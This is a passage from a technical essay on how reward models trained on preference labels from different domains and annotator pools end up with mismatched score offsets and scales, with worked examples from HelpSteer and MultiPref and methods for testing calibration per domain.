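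$$\operatorname{rank}[\,C,\;A\,] = K + p.$$

The condition requires that no weighted combination of the features be constant within every component, because such a combination would cancel out of every comparison. The example meets this condition because its rank is 4, which equals its two components plus its two weights.

### A domain marker and a second noise level

Two variations that are not in Li and Xu's paper show that the example is fragile. The first adds a third feature, with weight $w_3$, that is 0 for every coding answer and 1 for every advice answer. Both answers in any comparison have the same value of this feature, so $w_3$ cancels. The coding scores are still 0 and 3, but the advice scores are now $1 + w_3$ and $2 + w_3$. They could be 1 and 2, or 6 and 7, and the fit would be the same. The rank condition rules out this kind of feature, which is constant within each component.

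When the condition fails, Li and Xu add a constraint that sets the undetermined part of the weights to zero. Here that would give the unique answer $w_3 = 0$. This reproduces every choice probability, but so does $w_3 = 5$, so the uniqueness comes from the constraint and not from the annotators' choices.

A real reward model can easily form a marker for the domain, because it reads the prompt and can tell a Python function from a question about rent. Assuming that the reward varies smoothly doesn't help much either. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a network recovers the true reward up to a single constant if that reward is a sufficiently smooth function of known numerical features of the prompt and response. Their framework allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and they see no theoretical reason to avoid them. But if every comparison stays within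 one prompt, adding any smooth function of the prompt's features to a smooth reward gives another smooth reward that fits every label equally well.

The second variation gives each pool its own noise level. As with the hurried annotators earlier, choices determine only the ratio of score differences to noise, so Li and Xu fix the noise in advance. Fixing it at 1 for the coding pool sets the unit of the scores, but the advice pool's noise $\tau$ remains unknown:

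$$w_1 + w_2 = 3, \qquad \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\tau} = 1.$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. All the rows below predict the same 95% and 73%.

| Advice noise $\tau$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Repairs (0,0) and (1,1) | Replies (0,1) and (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 and 3 | −1 and 4 |

The better repair beats the better reply in the first row, ties with it in the second and loses to it in the third. More labels for the same two pairs wouldn't help, but a new kind of advice comparison could. If the advice annotators preferred a (1,1) reply to a (0,0) reply 73% of the time, then $(w_1 + w_2)/\tau$ would be 1 and $\tau$ would have to be 3. This determines $\tau$ only if both pools give the features the same weights, because more noise and weaker preferences have the same effect on choices.

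*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preferences alone leave the same ambiguity in reward models that learn a noise level for each response. To resolve this, the paper adds two absolute quality thresholds, or anchors. The probabilities that a response's quality exceeds each threshold give two equations, which determine its reward and noise level.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) apply the identification problem directly to domains. Their method infers the strength of preferences from signals such as response times, but an appendix discusses the limits of any such model. There they write that "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded" if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code. This remark is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it applies whether or not separate pools label the domains.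 Kaufmann and colleagues do allow for meaningful comparisons between items or features connected by similar training comparisons, which is how Li and Xu's example succeeds.

Fang and colleagues can be right about one use of reward scores and Kaufmann and colleagues about another. A shared function can learn from disconnected comparisons which of two answers to a new prompt people will prefer. Sharing is enough to fix score levels only if the function cannot shift all of a prompt's scores together. An ordinary reward model can, so Kaufmann and colleagues have the better case on levels.

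### What sets the levels in practice

Training still produces a definite score for every response, so something other than the labels must determine $c(x)$. In the example with the domain marker, it is either initialisation or regularisation. The labels don't affect $w_3$, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. If the developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, $w_3$ drifts towards zero.

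*Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives evidence that the starting point matters in real networks. Its 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on unfamiliar data, where models from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than models from the same run. The paper compared how the models ranked responses, not their score levels across domains, but it shows that models can fit the same labels equally well and still disagree about cases those labels do not cover.

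Features that responses in every domain share, such as length, also shift the domains' reward levels. Suppose a model learns from comparisons within prompts that 100 extra tokens are worth half a point. The average chosen Arena response in the *Rufus-Air* data was 976 tokens longer than the average chosen HH-RLHF response, so length alone would raise its score by almost 5 points. Annotators may have preferred the longer of two answers to the same question, but none of them compared a long answer to one question with a short answer to another.

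Some methods use a rule to set score levels. Hong and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, to restrain extreme scores rather than to align domains. If half of a batch is coding with an average of 8 and half is advice with an average of −8, the penalty is zero. Averages in random batches seldom cancel exactly, so the penalty still pulls each domain's average towards zero, but less strongly. That pull would be appropriate only if the average response were equally good in every domain.

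*Direct Preference Optimization* has a different rule built in. Its implicit reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the response, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response scores above zero if training has made it more likely. This gives every prompt a definite zero but, as with a judge's fixed reference response, zero need not mean the same quality in both domains.

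Score levels may still be meaningful even when the labels don't determine them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six public reward models to select the best 30% of responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score on a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt but removes much of the difference in score level between prompts.

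The selected responses became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The original selections had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and a random selection would have averaged 2.83. The largest loss was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model in the *Rufus-Air* table, which was trained on pairwise preferences. Its levels contained useful information about quality even though its training loss did not require them to. The most likely source is shared features, since features that distinguish good answers within a prompt can also distinguish prompts with better answers from prompts with worse ones.

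The same models give less encouraging results on HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Between 34% and 64% of the variation in their scores was between prompts, whereas the human ratings hardly varied between prompts. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's responses may be better, and the two datasets also had different raters and rating procedures, so the change can't be attributed to the annotators. On this evidence, score levels are informative within one dataset but can't be assumed to mean the same thing in another.

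### When sharing is a justified assumption

Whether score levels carry over depends on how similar the domains are. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably doesn't change which responses are helpful, so scores for the two versions should be comparable. But it also warns that the true reward may vary so irregularly between prompts that what a model learns from one does not transfer to another. Code repairs in Python and JavaScript seem closer to the first case, while a code repair and a reply to a flatmate seem closer to the second, especially if different people with different instructions labelled them.

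If a reward model scores responses by their features, its score levels can be compared across domains when the same features matter in both with the same weights, the annotators are equally noisy, and the prompt itself adds nothing to the score. Labels comparing responses to the same prompt can partly test the first two requirements. If the features vary in both domains, the laboratory can estimate the weights separately for each pool. Weights in different proportions would show that the pools apply different standards. Weights that differ by a common factor could reflect either a difference in noise or a difference in how much the annotators care about the features.

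Such labels cannot meet the last requirement. People might think that a partial repair of a very hard bug deserves more credit than its features suggest. That extra credit would be the same for every answer to the prompt, so it would cancel out of every label, even if the two pools' weights agreed perfectly. To detect it, the laboratory would need absolute ratings on a standard that both pools share, or somebody to compare answers to different prompts.

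## Why annotator pools produce different scales

A reward model can learn score gaps of different sizes from two annotator pools that judged the same kind of improvement. One pool may be more careful than the other, or its members may agree more about what is good. Differences in how a vendor or laboratory merges votes, discards awkward ones and weights each label can affect the gaps as much as differences between the annotators.

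### Noisy pools and divided pools

Noisy choices by annotators shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns. If two pools both value an improvement at 1 point but one is twice as noisy, the careful pool chooses the better response 73% of the time and the noisy pool 62%. The reward model then learns a gap of 1 from the careful pool and 0.5 from the noisy one. Every other gap halves too, so the noisy pool's domain ends up with half the scale.

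Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set this out in 1993 for the statistical models that market researchers use to explain choices between products. These models estimate the weight shoppers put on price, quality and so on, but only as that weight divided by the noise in their choices. If two groups of shoppers differ only in noise, a plot of one group's estimated weights against the other's is a straight line through zero. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is variation in noise, so that choice is "simply more random for some consumers than others". It compares models with varying noise, varying tastes and both on ten datasets. The subjects were consumers, not annotator pools, but a reward model is the same kind of choice model and has the same limitation.

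Noise comes from the task as well as the annotators. A programmer judging a 200-line repair without running it will guess more often than when judging a one-line fix. A vendor can reduce the noise by allowing more time or writing clearer instructions, but some domains will stay harder to judge than others, and scores in the harder domains will stay closer together.

A pool can also look noisy because its members have different preferences. Suppose half the annotators think a detailed reply is 3 points better than a short one, and the other half think it is 1 point worse. The first half choose the detailed reply 95% of the time and the second half 27% of the time, so the pool as a whole chooses it 61% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.45, although the annotators' average gap is 1 point. From the choices on this pair alone, the divided pool is almost indistinguishable from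 the pool with twice the noise.

Real annotators are often divided like this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as how long or complex a response should be, or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, the two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is a mistake. Among the disagreements the researchers classified, errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of those in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

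*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is a response's average chance of winning against the alternatives. Borda count reflects how many people prefer a response but largely ignores how strongly they prefer it.

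"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, is a slight nuisance to richer students and very valuable to poorer ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of students lose 0.1 points from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 1.92 points, but four out of five choose the response without the information, so the reward model wrongly scores that response higher, by $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

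Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also show that the order is correct if the hidden differences are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, but the gaps between scores can still shrink. Programmers who all follow one style guide will therefore tend to produce larger gaps than a mixed crowd of general annotators, even if the average member of each pool cares equally about the improvement.

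Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the models were trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone and 53% on the two combined. The two sets of labels followed different instructions and did not necessarily come from different pools, but separate pools often have separate instructions.

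An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels fell between the models trained only on helpfulness and only on harmlessness when tested on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. It scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model.

### Merging votes and dropping disagreements

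Many laboratories have several people judge each pair and then reduce their votes to one label. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response 70% of the time. The majority of three picks it

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784,$$

or 78% of the time. A reward model trained on individual labels learns a gap of 0.85, and one trained on majority labels learns 1.29. The annotators and the responses are the same in both cases.

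| Labels used for training | Share favouring the better response | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three annotators | 78% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five annotators | 84% | 1.64 |
| Only cases where all three annotators agree | 93% | 2.54 |

The last row, where the laboratory keeps only unanimous labels, has the largest effect. All three annotators pick the better response 34.3% of the time and the worse one 2.7% of the time. The odds therefore rise from 7 to 3 for one annotator to 343 to 27 for the kept labels, which is the original ratio cubed, so the gap exactly triples.

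*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses how majority voting affects logistic regression, the method behind reward-model training. Training on all the labels recovers the correct weights, but training on the majority votes of $m$ labellers multiplies those weights by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. This happens because the model fits the probability that a majority gets the answer right, rather than the probability that one person does. By this rule, a domain with nine labellers per pair should have reward gaps about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7, times as large as a domain with three. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, the exact calculation also gives 1.7.

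The theory assumes that all labellers weigh the features in the same way, but annotators with different tastes do not. Cheng and colleagues also find that majority votes are more robust when labellers' error rates follow a different curve from the one the model assumes. A laboratory might therefore reasonably use majority votes, but using them in only one of two domains would create a mismatch between the domains' reward scales.

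Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of each reward model, one on majority labels and one on all the individual labels, and testing both on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. On MultiPref pairs where the annotators agreed, the majority-label version gave the preferred response an average winning probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the version trained on all the labels. Those averages correspond to reward gaps of roughly 1.3 and 0.7. The difference was much smaller on HelpSteer2, where the averages were 75% and 72%, or gaps of about 1.1 and 0.9. The size of the effect is hard to predict, but both versions used the same people's judgments of the same responses, so the change in scale came from how the labels were processed.

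Some aggregation software estimates how reliable each annotator is instead of counting votes equally, but this doesn't guarantee a common scale either. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, examined 39 sets of human labels and found that majority voting is underconfident, while methods that model the annotators are overconfident. If a laboratory trained on one vendor's vote shares and another vendor's modelled probabilities, the errors could push the two scales in opposite directions. The finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues because it concerns how sure we should be that the winning label is correct, not how often a single annotator would choose it.

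*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA merges and filters ratings. Three to five annotators rate most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to choose 0. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings that are closest together and drops the pair if they span more than 2 points. Otherwise, it rounds their mean to a whole number. Before training, it drops the pairs whose rounded mean is 0.

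Suppose five annotators give ratings of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the final label is 2, meaning that the second response is "better". The label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the first response.

Under this rule, when a training label comes from three ratings, all three must favour the same response. Ratings on both sides of zero can be within 2 points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1, and the mean of three such ratings rounds to 0. If only three people rated the pair, this requirement is the unanimity rule in the last row of the table, which triples the gap. If five people rated it and all used the same strength, any three who agree are enough, so the rule amounts to a majority of five and the gap slightly less than doubles. A vendor that uses fewer annotators per pair would therefore produce the larger scale.

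Filtering also makes annotators look more consistent than they were, because it raises agreement scores without anyone judging more carefully. NVIDIA measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw ratings scored 0.489. Keeping the three closest ratings for each item and dropping the items with the widest spreads raised this to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878.

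### Labels with a stated strength

Ratings like these also record how strongly an annotator prefers a response, and a laboratory can use that strength $m$ in the training loss. Wang and colleagues compare two ways of doing so:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. NVIDIA's scaled loss instead counts a label of strength 2 as two labels.

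Their effects on the scale are very different. Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer the first response, and everyone, including the dissenters, states the same strength. We can find the gap at which the two sides' pulls cancel:

| Strength everyone states | Gap with the ordinary loss | Gap with the margin loss | Gap with the scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "slightly better" | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2, "better" | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
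| 3, "much better" | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |

With the margin loss, a pool that habitually says "much better" gets more than twice the gap of a pool that says "slightly better", even if both chose the first response equally often. The scaled loss avoids this when both sides use the same strength label, because it multiplies their pulls by the same number, but it changes the gap when the strengths differ. If the 73 say "better" and the 27 say "slightly better", the pulls count as 146 against 27, and the gap rises to 1.7. The scaled loss also gives an emphatic pool more influence over anything the two domains share, such as how much the model rewards length, because each of that pool's labels counts for more.

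On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two responses higher, the scaled loss scored 92.7% and the other two losses both scored 91.5%. That is a reason to use the scaled loss, but a ranking test doesn't measure whether the gaps between reward scores are the right size.

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons by preference strength only within a group where the strength signal should mean the same thing, such as the labels from one annotator. In simulations where each group had its own typical response time, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. A version that ignored the groups did only slightly better than ordinary training. On real labels from MultiPref, ranking by each annotator's stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically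 significant. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the small gain from stated strength partly to noisy self-reports and partly to a shortage of comparisons with different strengths.

### Two vendors in one dataset

The best public evidence about separate pools comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset that later helped to train the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It contains 40,476 samples, each with a conversation and two responses, labelled by more than 6,400 annotators. Scale AI supplied the annotators for three of the four subsets, and Translated supplied them for the fourth. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and the older ShareGPT.

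| Subset | Samples | Vendor | Extra requirement for annotators | Source of prompts | Standard deviation of labels | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | WildChat | 2.04 | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | WildChat | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Software engineering work | ShareGPT | 1.92 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT | 1.70 | 0.857 |

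The labels use the same scale from −3 to 3 and nearly the same filter as before. In the three Scale AI subsets they form two peaks, near −2 and 2, so annotators typically judged one response to be plainly better. The Multilingual labels have a single peak near 0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, while Translated's annotators hedged more. Under the written guidelines, annotators first rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A difference of 1 point could count as either "slightly better" or "better", and a difference of 2 as "better" or "much better", so two vendors could follow the same guidelines and still produce different preference strengths.

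Wang and colleagues' other explanation is that the Multilingual prompts were easier. ShareGPT's conversations date from before April 2023. Chatbots were weaker then, especially outside English, so users may have kept their requests simple. The two responses to a simple request would differ less, so hedged labels would be accurate.

Neither the vendor nor the source of the prompts can explain the pattern alone. The Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their labels have two peaks. Scale AI also labelled *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose labels have a single peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1.72, almost the same as Multilingual. The vendor could therefore explain the pattern only if Scale AI changed its training between projects or applied it differently. Differences in difficulty could account for all five sets of labels, but only because nobody measured difficulty independently. The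 one crude indicator available, the length of the conversation before the response, doesn't support the idea very well. This length averages 2,110 characters in Multilingual, much closer to General's 2,545 than to the 711 in HelpSteer2-Preference.

No two vendors labelled the same prompts, so the design can't separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of the prompts. Every Multilingual sample differs from every Scale AI sample in language as well as vendor, and the annotators had different qualifications. Sending a few hundred of the General prompts to English-speaking annotators at Translated would have separated the two effects.

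The filter probably exaggerates the contrast too, because it removes an emphatic pool's disagreements but keeps a hedging pool's as labels near zero. When one annotator says −2 and another says 2, the filter removes at least one of the ratings. When they say −1 and 1, it can keep both, and the label becomes 0. Since annotators could not choose a tie, the zeros come from pairs where annotators had mild, opposing preferences.

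The lower agreement of 0.857 is not evidence that Translated's annotators were less careful, because kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the overall spread of the labels, and the Multilingual labels are less spread out. Working backwards from the table, I get a typical difference of just under 1 point between two surviving ratings of the same pair in both General and Multilingual.

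 Both figures describe ratings that had already passed the filter, so they reveal little about how noisy the original ones were.

General and STEM come closest to a fair comparison of generalists with specialists, because they share a vendor, a source of prompts and a set of guidelines. Their spread and agreement are nearly identical, but the two groups may overlap. About 57% of the General annotators and 59% of the STEM annotators were in the United States, and 17% of each were in Britain. The Code annotators were a different workforce, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, yet their labels were almost as emphatic. This may be because a vendor's training matters more than who the annotators are, or because the prompts were similarly difficult.

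Annotators explained each choice in a sentence or two, and NVIDIA searched these explanations for keywords. Words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", appeared in 62% of the STEM explanations, 55% for Code, 49% for General and 42% for Multilingual. Words about length and detail appeared least often for Multilingual, at 22%, and most often for Code, at 38%, probably because the Code instructions told annotators to check whether the code had enough comments. The Multilingual explanations averaged 144 characters, against 223 to 247 for the others, so they had less room for any keyword. Relative to length, they mentioned correctness slightly more often than the General ones did.

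### Reward models trained on separate and pooled labels

All these figures describe labels, and a difference in labels doesn't necessarily produce a difference in scores. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the subsets, separately and together. Their English model used the three Scale AI subsets, and their Multilingual model used Translated's. They tested each on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both check whether a model ranks the better of two responses to a prompt above the other.

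| Training data | Scalar model, RM-Bench | Scalar model, JudgeBench | Generative model, RM-Bench | Generative model, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (General, STEM and Code) | 79.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

The scalar model trained on all the data did worse on both tests than either model trained on part of it. Pooling isn't always harmful, since the English model beat the models trained on General, STEM or Code alone. Performance fell when NVIDIA added the other vendor's labels, which were also the non-English labels.

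The English and Multilingual models seem to have learned different standards from their labels, especially about length. When both responses were concise, the two models picked the better one almost equally often, 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the worse response was wordier, the English model's rate fell to 59.8% and the Multilingual model's only to 78.3%. A mismatch in offset or scale can't directly explain this difference, because neither changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. If the pools had differed only in noise, one model's score gaps would be a multiple of the other's, and the two would have ranked every pair alike.

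The difference could have come from patterns in the labels. The preferred response was on average 9% longer than the rejected one in General, 11% longer in STEM and 19% longer in Code, but only 4% longer in Multilingual. However, the preferred responses in Multilingual also had 263% more headings than the rejected ones, a bigger difference than in any other subset, so the length figures alone don't establish that Translated's annotators cared less about presentation.

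Instructions could matter more than expertise. A model trained only on Code labels, from people with software engineering experience, scored 65.5% on the coding part of RM-Bench, while one trained only on STEM labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the benchmark rewards only correct code, whereas they had also asked annotators to consider comments and good style. The programmers may have judged well by a standard that the benchmark did not use.

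The generative model handled the mixture better. On JudgeBench, training on all four subsets beat training on either part. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that such a model can adapt to what matters in each subset, which is plausible because a written critique can cover code comments for a program and fluency for a Korean letter. But on RM-Bench the pooled version scored lowest of the three, though only a tenth of a point below the English version. The generative models also started from a different language model, already trained to reason, so the critiques may not be the only reason they did better.

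The different attitudes to length carried over into the language models that NVIDIA trained with the scalar reward models. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the starting model's responses averaged 3,020 characters. Training with the English reward model raised this to 10,203, while training with the Multilingual one lowered it slightly to 2,946. The English run also lasted 430 steps, against 90 for the Multilingual run, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

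### The same pairs labelled by different people

There is still no comparison of scores from pools that judged the same responses. MultiPref has the data to make one. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, 227 crowdworkers labelled responses to 5,323 prompts, and four workers with different levels of expertise judged each pair. A researcher could train two reward models from the same starting network on the same pairs, one with the experts' labels and one with the other workers' labels, and then compare the score gaps on new responses. Each model would need several training runs, because two models trained on identical labels can also differ.

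No published study appears to report separate reward scales for experts and non-experts. Zhang and colleagues compared majority labels with individual ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement and stated preference strength, but neither does this. It is hard to predict how the scales would differ. Experts should make fewer mistakes about whether an answer is correct, which would widen the gaps between their reward scores. But they may also hold firmer and more varied opinions about what makes a good answer, and confident annotators who disagree can produce gaps as small as those from annotators who are guessing.

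## How to test calibration in each domain

A laboratory can check its own scores against labels that it kept out of training. It can test how well the scores predict which of two responses people will prefer, and whether they also indicate how good a single response is.

*Pairwise calibration* concerns gaps. Among all the pairs in domain $d$ whose scores differ by $g$, people should prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts:

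$$P(\text{higher-scoring response preferred} \mid \text{gap}=g,\ \text{domain}=d) = \sigma(g).$$

A gap of 1 should therefore win 73% of the time in coding and 73% of the time in advice. *Pointwise calibration* concerns single responses and needs an outside measure $u$, such as a human rating from 1 to 7, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $u$ among responses that score $s$ should be the same function of $s$ in every domain:

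$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r=s,\ \text{domain}=d] = h(s).$$

If the reward is supposed to be a probability of correctness, then $h(s)=s$, so 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

Suppose annotators choose the tactful reply over the blunt one 73% of the time and rate the tactful reply 5 out of 7. The clean repair also gets a 5, and its reward score is 2.

| Scores of the tactful and blunt replies | Is the tactful reply ranked first? | Predicted share choosing it (observed: 73%) | Score of a reply rated 5 (a repair rated 5 scores 2) |
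|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Yes | 73% | 2 |
| Doubled, to 4 and 2 | Yes | 88% | 4 |
| Raised by 3, to 5 and 4 | Yes | 73% | 5 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. It is the same in all three rows, so it detects neither a wrong scale nor an offset. Pairwise calibration detects the doubling but not the added 3 points, and pointwise calibration detects both.

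Pairwise accuracy doesn't always reflect how well a fixed score threshold works. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta added a term to the loss of its safety reward model that taught the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses caught at a fixed score threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

It also matters who labels the test pairs. In the earlier example of hurried annotators, the two pools valued an improvement equally, but the careful pool chose the better response 88% of the time and the hurried pool 73%. A reward model with gaps of 2 and 1 is perfectly calibrated for each pool, so a test on each pool's own labels would miss the mismatch. A single careful panel labelling the test pairs in both domains would reveal it, because in the hurried pool's domain the panel would choose the better response 88% of the time,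 while the model predicts 73%. The panel would have to be competent to judge both code and advice, but it wouldn't have to compare one with the other.

Differences between raters also affect pointwise tests. If strict programmers rate the code and lenient generalists rate the advice, the difference in strictness will look like an offset in the reward scores. In mathematics, a laboratory can avoid this by using an answer key instead of raters. For different languages, it can translate the same answers and compare how often they score above a threshold in each language.

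### Errors that cancel when domains are pooled

Suppose a laboratory tests equal numbers of coding and advice pairs, all with a score gap of 1. People prefer the higher-scoring response in 82% of the coding pairs and 62% of the advice pairs. The average is 72%, within a point of the predicted 73%, so the reward model looks calibrated overall even though its prediction is 9 points too low in coding and 11 points too high in advice.

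These errors are large. The 82% win rate in coding corresponds to a score gap of about 1.5, and the 62% win rate in advice to a gap of about 0.5, so a point of score represents roughly three times as strong a preference in coding as in advice. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain under two sets of conditions, and it rains 20% of the time under one and 40% under the other, the forecasts are right on average but wrong for each set.

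The usual correction for a wrong scale is a *temperature*, a number $T_d$ that divides every gap in the domain, so that the predicted probability becomes $\sigma(g/T_d)$. The laboratory picks the value that makes the test choices most probable, which is 0.66 for coding and 2.04 for advice. A single temperature fitted to the pooled pairs would be 1.06, which barely changes the predictions.

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the predictions into $B$ bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

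$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. In the example, the ECE is 0.01 for the pooled pairs, 0.09 for coding and 0.11 for advice. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair in both directions, once with each response listed first. Otherwise, a dataset that always listed the preferred response first would have an observed frequency of 100% in every bin.

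Papers commonly report one ECE for a whole benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives 5.18% for its best model on RewardBench, against 26.72% for the baseline. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 2.76% for their reward model and 8.81% for an older one, ArmoRM, on RM-Bench, whose prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. They first converted each model's score gaps into probabilities by *Platt scaling*, with a single slope and shift fitted across all subjects. An ECE for a whole benchmark can be low even if a model is overconfident in some domains and underconfident in others.

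When each domain is tested separately, a model can look badly calibrated in a domain only because that domain has few test labels. ECE adds up absolute errors, so chance deviations don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 73% for ten pairs, the observed frequency will differ from 73% by about 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 pairs, the average difference is about 1 point. A fair comparison between domains therefore needs samples of similar size.

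ECE also ignores whether the predictions are informative. If half of all answers are correct, a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has an ECE of zero. For this reason Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but judge models by *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected result to someone who states the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If an event with true probability $q$ gets the prediction $p$, the expected score is

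$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. The model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A model that gives half the answers 90% and the other half 10%, and is right about those rates, also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09.

In the pooled example, predicting 73% for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.202, and fitting a temperature to each domain lowers it to 0.192. The improvement is small because most of the score comes from $q(1-q)$, the annotators' inconsistency, which no prediction can remove. But the improvement is visible in the pooled data, whereas the pooled ECE of 0.01 did not reveal the miscalibration within domains.

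### Tests within one prompt

Several published calibration tests compare responses only within a prompt, so they can't detect offsets. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where most tasks require a model to pick the one correct response out of four. They converted each model's four scores into the probability that each response was best, then computed the ECE. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

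*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, that have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 4, green 3.5 and brown 1, the model passes. If green scores only 2, the model still ranks both correct answers above brown, but it fails because red and green, which are equally correct, differ by 2 points, while green and brown differ by only 1.

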